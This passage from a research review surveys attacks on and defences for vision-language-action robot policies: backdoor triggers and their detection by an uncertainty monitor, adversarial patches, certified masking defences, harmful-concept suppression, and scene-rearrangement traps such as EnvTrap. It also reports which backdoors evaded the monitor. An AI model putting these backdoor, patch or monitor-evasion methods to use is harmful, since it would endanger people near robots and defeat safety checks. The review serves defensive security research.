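*TrustVLA*, published in July 2026, monitors what happens inside a backdoored model when its trigger appears. For each token at each layer, it converts the internal vector into a score for every word in the model's vocabulary. It adds the exponentials of those scores to get a total amount of evidence E, then computes an uncertainty

u = V / (E + 2V)

where V is the number of words in the vocabulary. The value is close to 0.5 when there is little evidence and falls towards zero as evidence accumulates.

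In a clean image, u varies from place to place. Under BadVLA and INFUSE (the backdoor designed to survive fine-tuning), u became almost uniform in the late layers and unusually varied in the early ones. The monitor combines both signs into one score and sets its alarm threshold using only clean runs.

After an alarm, the method looks for the trigger among image regions that receive unusually high attention in the late layers. It masks small groups of up to 16 of the 256 image tokens and checks whether the score returns to normal. If it does, the method fills in that part of the image from the surrounding pixels and asks the policy for a new action. If masking small groups doesn't restore the score, it reports a possible threat instead of attempting a repair.

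The table shows success rates averaged over the four LIBERO suites. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of trigger-free successes lost when the trigger appears.

| Model and backdoor | No trigger, before | No trigger, defended | Trigger, before | Trigger, defended | ASR, before → defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, BadVLA | 97.1% | 97.0% | 0% | 90.2% | 100% → 7.0% |
| OpenVLA, INFUSE | 96.0% | 95.7% | 0% | 93.7% | 100% → 2.2% |
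| π0.5, BadVLA | 90.1% | – | 0.3% | 81.0% | 99.7% → 10.6% |

The monitor raised no false alarms in 2,000 clean OpenVLA trials with either backdoor. It detected 1,989 of 2,000 BadVLA trials and all 2,000 INFUSE trials, so imperfect repair caused most of the remaining failures.

A physical arm running a backdoored π0.5 was harder to protect. With a purple block as the trigger, it completed 1 of 30 trials on each of two tasks, putting strawberries in a bowl and stacking blocks. The defence raised this to 15 of 30 for the strawberries and 24 of 30 for the blocks. Without the trigger or the defence, the same policy completed 17 and 28.

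The researchers also trained backdoors with a penalty that kept the monitored features close to normal. The monitor still detected all 100 triggered trials, and the defence restored most or all of the lost performance. These results are encouraging, but they cover only two penalty strengths on one suite.

The choice of backdoor may matter more. In *TMT*'s comparison, TrustVLA missed nearly every DropVLA run, perhaps because DropVLA leaves a much fainter trace than BadVLA does. A low false-alarm rate is therefore not evidence that a model is clean.

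### Suppressing harmful concepts

A robot can also do harm by correctly following a dangerous instruction. *SAFE-Dict* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by looking for hazardous concepts in the model's activations. A vision-language model first lists concepts from the robot's training data, such as "bowl" and "gasoline". A language model then writes several instructions about each concept and rates the concept's harmfulness from 0 to 1. The VLA processes each concept's instructions, and the main direction in which its activations vary becomes that concept's entry in a dictionary.

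While the robot works, the method expresses each activation vector h as a combination of a few dictionary entries:

z = argmin ‖h − Dz‖² + α‖z‖₁ + β‖z‖²

D contains the concept directions, and z the strength of each concept. The α term penalises using many concepts, and the β term penalises large strengths. The harm score is Σ wᵢ|zᵢ|, where wᵢ is the harmfulness rating of concept i. If the score exceeds 0.85, the method shrinks up to eight of the most harmful concepts to 40% of their strength and rebuilds h. For example, if "gasoline" has a rating of 1 and a strength of 0.9, its strength falls to 0.36. The part of h that D doesn't capture stays unchanged.

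The main test used Libero-Harm, a set of LIBERO tasks with added hazards, such as putting a can of gasoline on a lit stove. Attack success here refers to dangerous instructions, not patches or triggers.

| Model | Defence | Attack success | Clean success |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | None | 84.7% | 78.6% |
| OpenVLA | Safety prompt | 41.2% | 67.4% |
| OpenVLA | Concept dictionary | 7.8% | 75.8% |
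| π0.5 | None | 86.3% | 79.4% |
| π0.5 | Safety prompt | 44.5% | 69.2% |
| π0.5 | Concept dictionary | 9.1% | 76.9% |

The dictionary blocked far more of the dangerous instructions than the safety prompt did, and it reduced ordinary performance less. Its coverage depends on which concepts it contains. In a test on Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, a dictionary built for Libero-Harm cut the attack success rate from 73.4% to 10.9%, while one from another benchmark cut it only to 27.6%.

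The study also tested the defence on vision-language models against existing jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request. The defence cut attack success on Llama-3.2-Vision from 73.8% to 6.3%. The main results don't cover adversarial patches, planted triggers or jailbreaks optimised to evade the dictionary. There is little reason to expect the defence to stop patches or triggers, because a patch that makes the arm miss a bowl, for example, need not activate any concept that sounds dangerous.

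### What can a certificate guarantee?

Certification offers a way out of the contest between defences and adaptive attacks by proving that no attack within stated limits can change a result by more than a stated amount. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) provides such a proof for patches and object textures that fit inside a square of known size in the image. The proof holds for any colours and any method of making the attack.

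The method covers parts of the image with blank masks, spaced so that at least one completely hides any patch up to a set size. Masks M pixels wide that move in steps of s pixels can hide any patch up to M − s + 1 pixels wide. For instance, masks 75 pixels wide in steps of 38 work for patches up to 38 pixels wide, but not for the 50-pixel patches used against OpenVLA.

The defender doesn't know which mask hides the patch. The method therefore applies each mask i, records the action Aᵢ, and then adds every second mask j in turn to get the actions Aᵢⱼ. It accepts Aᵢ only if

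d(Aᵢⱼ, Aᵢ) ≤ τ · Qᵢⱼ  for every j

where d measures the difference between actions, Qᵢⱼ is the usual difference for that pair of masks on clean images, and τ is a tolerance. One of the second masks must hide the patch, so one Aᵢⱼ is free of the attacker's influence. The accepted action is therefore close to an action the model would choose with the patch covered.

This guarantees a similar action, but not a completed task. An accepted action can still be wrong if the masks hide something important, and a policy like π0 can fail after quite small errors. Lu, Peng and colleagues prove task success only by also assuming that every run made up of sufficiently similar actions succeeds. They support this assumption with experiments but can't guarantee that it holds for a new task.

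The main tests used a tolerance chosen to give a new clean run at least a 50% chance of passing every check. Certifying more clean runs would require a looser tolerance, which would weaken the guarantee.

The table gives averages over the four LIBERO suites. "Certified" counts trials in which the robot finished the task and every action passed the check.

| Model | Patch: success | Patch: certified | Texture: success | Texture: certified |
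|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, retrained on masked images | 94.0% | 82.5% | 70.3% | 56.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0% | 94.0% | 78.0% | 76.8% |
| π0 | 83.5% | 61.8% | 84.0% | 62.5% |
| π0.5 | 90.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% | 88.5% |

The main results don't include success rates without the defence, and this omission matters most for π0. In the original UPA-RFAS experiments, π0 completed 86% of tasks under the UPA-RFAS patch with no defence. If the attack here was no stronger, the 83.5% success rate with the defence may not be an improvement.

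On a real Piper arm, π0.5 succeeded in 9 of 10 trials without a patch, 4 of 10 with the patch, and 6 of 10 with both the patch and the defence. The gain of two trials could easily be due to chance, and only 3 of the 6 successes with the defence were certified.

The method is also slow. With 64 masks, it needs at least 66 predictions per decision and could need more than 4,000. At OpenVLA's speed of about six predictions a second, even the best case would take about 11 seconds unless the predictions ran in parallel. If no action passes, the robot carries out the best available one without a guarantee. An operator could make it stop instead, but an attacker might then use the defence to freeze the robot.

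Randomised smoothing, which offers a different certificate, runs a model on many noisy copies of an input and proves that the most common answer can't change if the input changes by less than a certain amount. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends this to models that generate sequences. The extended method sorts each response into a category, such as a command for a service robot, and its proof requires a limit on how often the sorting is wrong. The method could certify that "pick up the cup" remains the chosen command, but not that a long series of continuous movements will pick up the cup safely.

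### Which defences faced an adaptive attacker?

The table covers the adaptive tests described above. In every row but the last, the attackers knew the defence and optimised against it. The last row reports a proof instead of an experiment.

| Defence | Designed against | Adaptive test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | Patches | Yes, one attack | DRIFT's ASR rose from 2% to 28.7% |
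| EDPA's fine-tuning | Patches | Yes, two suites | 85.4% success on Goal, 43.8% on Long |
| Reused updates | Patches | Yes, two suites | 81.2% success on Goal, 46.6% on Long |
| SARF | Patches | None reported | – |
| Visual-proprioceptive consistency | Patches | Yes, one suite | Patches were either detectable or weak |
| TrustVLA | Visual backdoors | Yes, 100 triggered trials | Detected all 100 |
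| Concept dictionary | Harmful instructions | None reported | – |
| CertVLA | Patches and textures of limited size | Covered by proof | Guarantees similar actions only |

Most of these tests adapted a single existing attack. They give a lower limit on what an informed attacker could do, since someone with more time might find a better objective. The consistency check and TrustVLA have the most promising results, but they address different threats. A developer worried about both patches and backdoors would need to run them together, which these studies don't test.

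### Limits outside the model

A separate controller can limit the arm's speed, force and workspace without interpreting the image or the instruction. These limits apply regardless of what caused the movement, so they are useful even against attacks that nobody anticipated, provided the attacker can't alter the controller or the sensors it relies on.

A speed limit restricts how far the arm can travel before someone reacts. A hand limited to 0.25 metres per second can move at most 12.5 cm during the half-second that π0 may act without a new image. A workspace limit uses the measured joint angles to keep the arm inside a set region, but it can't keep a person from reaching into that region. A force limit restricts how hard the arm can push, which may prevent a crushing injury, but a knife can cut with very little force.

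These limits directly address some of the harm measured in attack experiments, such as the increase in collisions and excessive force caused by SABER's edited instructions. But developers can't assume a VLA comes with such protection, since the controllers used with π0 have no collision detection.

Many successful attacks, such as freezing the arm or opening the gripper early, stay within ordinary limits on speed and force. A backdoored robot can put the wrong object on a plate with normal movements. Stopping the arm can also be dangerous if it is holding something heavy or blocking someone's way.

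Wen, Yang and colleagues note that their concept dictionary doesn't address unstable control, perception failures or unexpected contact, and that these need safeguards at the level of the whole system. None of the defence studies above measured how much limits on speed, force or workspace would reduce injuries or damage during an attack.

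## What do the existing tests leave out?

Many VLAs fail even without an attack. If a robot fails when its camera is moved, its failures with a patch in view may come from general fragility rather than the patch's pattern. Most attack experiments also cover a narrow range of robots and count only failed tasks, so they miss cases where a robot completes its task but causes damage on the way.

### Failures without an attacker

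*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten open models in the LIBERO simulator, changing one thing at a time. It did not use an optimiser to choose the changes. The table gives success rates for five of the models.

| What changed | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-FAST | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.5% | 97.1% | 94.2% | 85.5% | 95.2% |
| Camera position | 1.1% | 59.7% | 15.8% | 66.4% | 4.3% |
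| Arm's starting pose | 4.1% | 37.2% | 6.6% | 24.8% | 50.3% |
| Lighting | 4.4% | 85.8% | 79.6% | 73.0% | 59.1% |
| Background | 25.3% | 92.4% | 78.5% | 67.7% | 80.0% |
| Image noise | 19.3% | 76.7% | 79.4% | 75.8% | 25.3% |
| Object layout | 31.6% | 77.1% | 70.4% | 70.3% | 34.3% |

OpenVLA did badly under every change, while the other models had more specific weaknesses. π0 did slightly better than π0-FAST under new lighting but much worse with a moved camera, so neither was more robust to every change. Some changes were also larger than an accidental knock would cause, since the camera could move to twice its usual distance or by 15° to 75° around the scene.

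When the main camera moved, the usual version of OpenVLA-OFT, which has a second camera on the wrist, succeeded in 59.7% of trials, compared with only 16.8% for a version without the wrist camera. Training on more than 20,000 varied recordings raised the success rate of another version from 55.6% to 92.8% with a moved camera, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with a new starting pose.

State Backdoor did not test an unmodified policy in its shifted starting pose. The *LIBERO-Plus* results add to the doubts about State Backdoor, because π0 with no backdoor failed in more than 90% of the trials with a new starting pose, although State Backdoor's shifts may have been smaller.

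Newer models are less fragile. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that ABot-M0 completed 96.75% of ordinary LIBERO trials and 80.03% of the *LIBERO-Plus* variants without extra training. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% for its own model on the same benchmark, 2.1 points above π0.5. Ordinary fragility is therefore a stronger alternative explanation for failures in OpenVLA than in later models.

### Separating fragility from the attack

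Two controls divide the failures by cause. A clean run shows how often the robot fails anyway. A random change of the same kind, such as a patch of noise in the same place, shows how much harm any disturbance of that sort would do. With F for the failure rate,

F_attack − F_clean = (F_random − F_clean) + (F_attack − F_random)

The first bracket measures ordinary fragility, and the second measures what the attacker gains by choosing the change carefully.

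Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) ran all three conditions in LIBERO for *Eva-VLA*. They rotated objects, added a light source, or put a natural image such as a barcode on the table. For the attack condition, a search program tried 10 settings in each of 50 rounds and moved towards those that disrupted the robot most. The program needed no access to the model's weights, and it changed the image's position but not its pattern. The results table shows average failure rates over the four suites, and its last two columns give the two brackets in percentage points.

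| Model and change | Clean | Random | Worst found | Fragility | Gain from search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, rotated object | 23.5% | 56.0% | 83.0% | 32.5 | 27.0 |
| OpenVLA, lighting | 23.5% | 38.0% | 63.0% | 14.5 | 25.0 |
| OpenVLA, image on table | 23.5% | 33.0% | 71.0% | 9.5 | 38.0 |
| π0.5, rotated object | 4.0% | 35.0% | 86.0% | 31.0 | 51.0 |
| π0.5, lighting | 4.0% | 5.0% | 12.0% | 1.0 | 7.0 |
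| π0.5, image on table | 4.0% | 12.0% | 46.0% | 8.0 | 34.0 |

Fragility explains more than half of the added failures only for OpenVLA with rotated objects. Some of those rotations may also make the task itself harder, since the search could turn an object to any angle, including upside down. The worst settings were quite specific. π0.5's failure rate on the Spatial suite fell from 98% to 18%, the same as for random rotations, when the team spread its worst rotations over a range ten times as wide.

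The same comparison supports the strongest patch results in simulation, where random noise did far less harm than the optimised pattern. Few physical trials included the controls needed for this comparison. For example, the main text of *Eva-VLA* describes severe failures on a real Piper arm but gives no success rates.

A model can be both fragile and open to attack, and fragility makes sabotage easy. Someone who wants to stop a robot running π0 may only need to turn its camera, which requires no expertise and looks like an accident. Fragility also makes an attack harder to prove, because the operator has seen similar failures before.

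Making a model robust to ordinary visual changes doesn't remove the threat from an attacker who has its weights. OpenVLA-OFT kept a 92.4% success rate when backgrounds changed, but in tests by Zhang, Yang and colleagues, optimised patches on both cameras made it fail most trials on the Goal suite.

### When the usual action becomes dangerous

*EnvTrap* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, November 2026) describes an attack in which someone only rearranges objects already in the scene. For example, a robot might be told to clear a desk. It can pick up a book without trouble in the safe layout, but in the trap layout the book supports something heavy, which falls when the robot pulls the book away.

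The attack succeeds if

h(Y(π, ℓ, E_safe)) = 0  and  h(Y(π, ℓ, E_trap)) = 1

where Y is the outcome when policy π follows instruction ℓ in scene E, and h is 1 if that outcome is hazardous.

Each trap has a matched harmless layout, called a null-trap, with the same objects at the same average distance but without the dangerous relation. For example, the heavy object might stand beside the book. No object moves more than 0.5 metres, and the target stays visible. The researchers kept a set of layouts only if the trap stayed stable for 30 simulated seconds without the robot, the intended action set it off, and the same action was harmless in the other two layouts. Five volunteers also had to judge the scenes plausible.

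The table shows results for the four VLAs in simulation. Liu, Lei and colleagues measured the columns in separate experiments.

| Model | Safe layout: task completed without hazard | Trap: hazard | Null-trap: hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 81.4% | 80.0% | 1.4% |
| π0 | 95.7% | 92.9% | 0% |
| RT-2 | 84.3% | 81.4% | 0.7% |
| RDT | 88.6% | 78.6% | 0% |

The low null-trap rates show that the dangerous relation is necessary for the hazard, but not that the robot noticed any difference between the layouts. The selection process kept only null-traps in which the intended action did no harm, so a robot doing its usual task would rarely cause a hazard there. The robot's actions are better evidence of whether it noticed a difference. In 91% to 95% of cases, the models' first eight actions were identical in the safe and trap layouts. However, the definition of "identical" doesn't specify a tolerance,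 which matters for π0 and RDT because their outputs are continuous.

Ten volunteers looked at images of 30 scenes and identified 96.0% of the traps and 95.3% of the safe layouts.

The team also ran OpenVLA, π0 and RDT on physical robots, with 420 trials for each kind of layout. The robots completed 59.0% of tasks in the safe layouts. They caused a hazard in 82.4% of trials with traps and 1.2% of those with null-traps. The hazard rate can exceed the success rate because a clumsy attempt can knock over a stack even if it fails at the task. These results are strong evidence that the traps work outside simulation, although each of the seven hazard categories had only one physical task.

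Some categories don't fit the description of an attack that only moves objects. Two involve putting plastic in a hot pan or unsafe material in a running microwave, where the instruction seems at least as much of a problem as the layout. Two others depend on the robot gripping an object too shallowly or carrying it too fast.

EnvTrap changes the consequences of the robot's action without changing the action itself, as adversarial perturbations and backdoors do. The camera shows the real scene accurately, and the robot finds the right object. Nobody optimises an input to make the model err or modifies its weights, so EnvTrap is neither an adversarial perturbation in the sense used here nor a backdoor. A detector that looks for strange image features or traces of a trigger would be unlikely to flag it.

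For their defence, Liu, Lei and colleagues instead trained a vision-language model on EnvTrap scenes to predict whether a proposed action is hazardous, and blocked the action if so. On the physical robots, this cut the hazard rate in traps from 82.4% to 19.5%. Collisions with an obstacle in front of the target remained common, at 35% to 50%. A robot can also avoid the hazard by stopping, and the results don't show how often the defended robots completed the task safely in a trap layout.

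A related method, *RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), does use optimisation. It places a hazard where the robot normally moves, then adjusts the hazard over several rounds until the robot behaves unsafely. Its attack success rate across six models was up to 95.5% within ten rounds.

### Which parts of a robot have researchers tested?

The survey by Liu, Guo and colleagues gives the clearest count, up to 15 August 2026. It has 58 attack records and 61 defence records, for robots controlled by VLAs and by other large models. The table shows seven of the survey's twelve categories, and one study can count in several rows.

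| Part of the system | Attacks | Defences |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras and other sensors | 29 | 20 |
| Actions, code and robot skills | 29 | 46 |
| Models, training data and suppliers | 16 | 12 |
| Networks and connecting software | 6 | 2 |
| Position, joint readings and other world state | 4 | 8 |
| Communication between robots | 4 | 4 |
| Memory and retrieved information | 2 | 2 |

Only 25 of the survey's attack entries concern VLAs, and it lists some kind of physical test for 13 of them. That count is approximate, because the survey marks AttackVLA and DropVLA as simulation only when both included trials on a Franka arm, and marks DRIFT as physical when its results come from simulation. The survey doesn't list touch, force or depth sensing as the target of any of the 25 attacks.

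The tests also cover a narrow range of tasks. In most of the attack experiments, a robot arm moves small objects on a table, although Li, Yin and colleagues discuss six kinds of deployment, including public spaces and outdoor work.

*VLA-RISK*, a benchmark submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference, is broader, with 296 scenarios and 3,784 episodes. It adds misleading words to camera images or changes an instruction so that the robot can't carry it out. It tests OpenVLA and π0 on simulated arms, and OpenEMMA on recorded driving scenes. In the driving tests, the model predicts a path but no car moves, so its errors don't affect the images it receives next. The benchmark includes no physical robots.

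*VLA-RISK* concludes that changed instructions do more damage than changed images, with average attack success rates of 64.0% and 38.9%. But the two rates are calculated differently. The image rate is the share of successes lost, while the instruction rate is the share that remain, on the reasoning that the robot should have refused an impossible request. A model that ignored the changed words would therefore have a 100% attack success rate. Using the image measure for both, OpenVLA lost 13% to 24% of its successes on simple manipulation tasks when the instruction changed, and 52% to 63% when misleading words appeared in the image. The results table has no control with neutral words in the image, so some of the visual effect may come from having any text in view.

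### Humanoids, mobile robots and private models

As of 15 August 2026, no title in the survey's attack list mentioned a humanoid. The survey lists mobile robots, four-legged robots and arms as physical test platforms, but not humanoids. Cost probably explains the lack of physical trials, but not the lack of simulated ones. NVIDIA designed its open GR00T models for humanoids, but TRACO attacked a GR00T policy on a tabletop arm. Results from arms may also understate the danger for humanoids, which could fall over if they freeze or make one bad movement.

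Mobile robots have received more attention, mostly in systems where a language model plans the route or issues commands. The survey includes attacks on navigation agents and prompt injection against mobile robots, but none of its 25 VLA entries mentions a mobile robot. VicOne's robot dog ran a VLA, but only in a public demonstration. Open models and simulators exist here too, so the gap seems to come more from researchers' choices than from a lack of access.

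As of early December 2026, none of the attack studies discussed here had clearly tested a closed commercial policy. The main obstacle is access. *EnvTrap* is a possible exception because it includes Google's RT-2. But it describes the VLAs it tested as released checkpoints, and RT-2 has no well-known public release, so it is unclear which model it tested. Some tests don't require access to the weights. With the owner's permission, anyone could rearrange objects around a commercial robot or show it a patch made using another model.

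### Teams of robots and long deployments

The survey's four records of attacks on communication between robots concern language-model planners or robot software in general. As of 15 August 2026, none of them involved a test on a team of VLAs. A single patch in a shared workspace might disrupt several robots at once, or one robot's mistake might create a scene that another can't handle. Researchers could study both possibilities in simulation with open models, but nobody in this body of work appears to have done so.

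Attack trials are also short. OpenVLA averaged about 280 steps on the *VLA-RISK* tasks from LIBERO-Long, or less than a minute at six actions a second. The simulator then resets the scene. These trials can't show whether a patch still works after weeks of wear, how often an everyday object sets off a backdoor by accident, or whether regular model updates remove either threat.

A robot with long-term memory could also store a malicious instruction and act on it again later. The survey found only two attacks on memory or retrieved information, and neither targeted a VLA. Physical trials lasting months would be expensive, but long simulated runs would not require special access. As of April 2026, Li, Yin and colleagues still listed continuous learning and the safety of whole robot fleets among the field's future directions.

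### Injury and damage

Task success is a poor measure of harm, but some newer work measures harm more directly. *EnvTrap* counts falls, spills and collisions, and *SABER* counts excessive force and other constraint violations. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark for measuring the gap between task success and safety.

None of these results measures how often people would be injured. *EnvTrap* labels each trap as a risk to people, property or the robot, but its main results don't separate the three. As of early December 2026, none of the physical attack studies discussed here had reported how hard a misdirected arm would hit a person.

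Researchers can't ethically expose people to such an attack. Liu, Guo and colleagues recommend that dangerous tests use safety cages, low speeds, soft targets and an independent emergency stop. Those precautions protect the researchers but limit the forces they can measure. A dummy with force sensors would avoid much of this problem and wouldn't require access to a private model, so the measurements are missing partly because of safety limits and partly because researchers have chosen to study other things.
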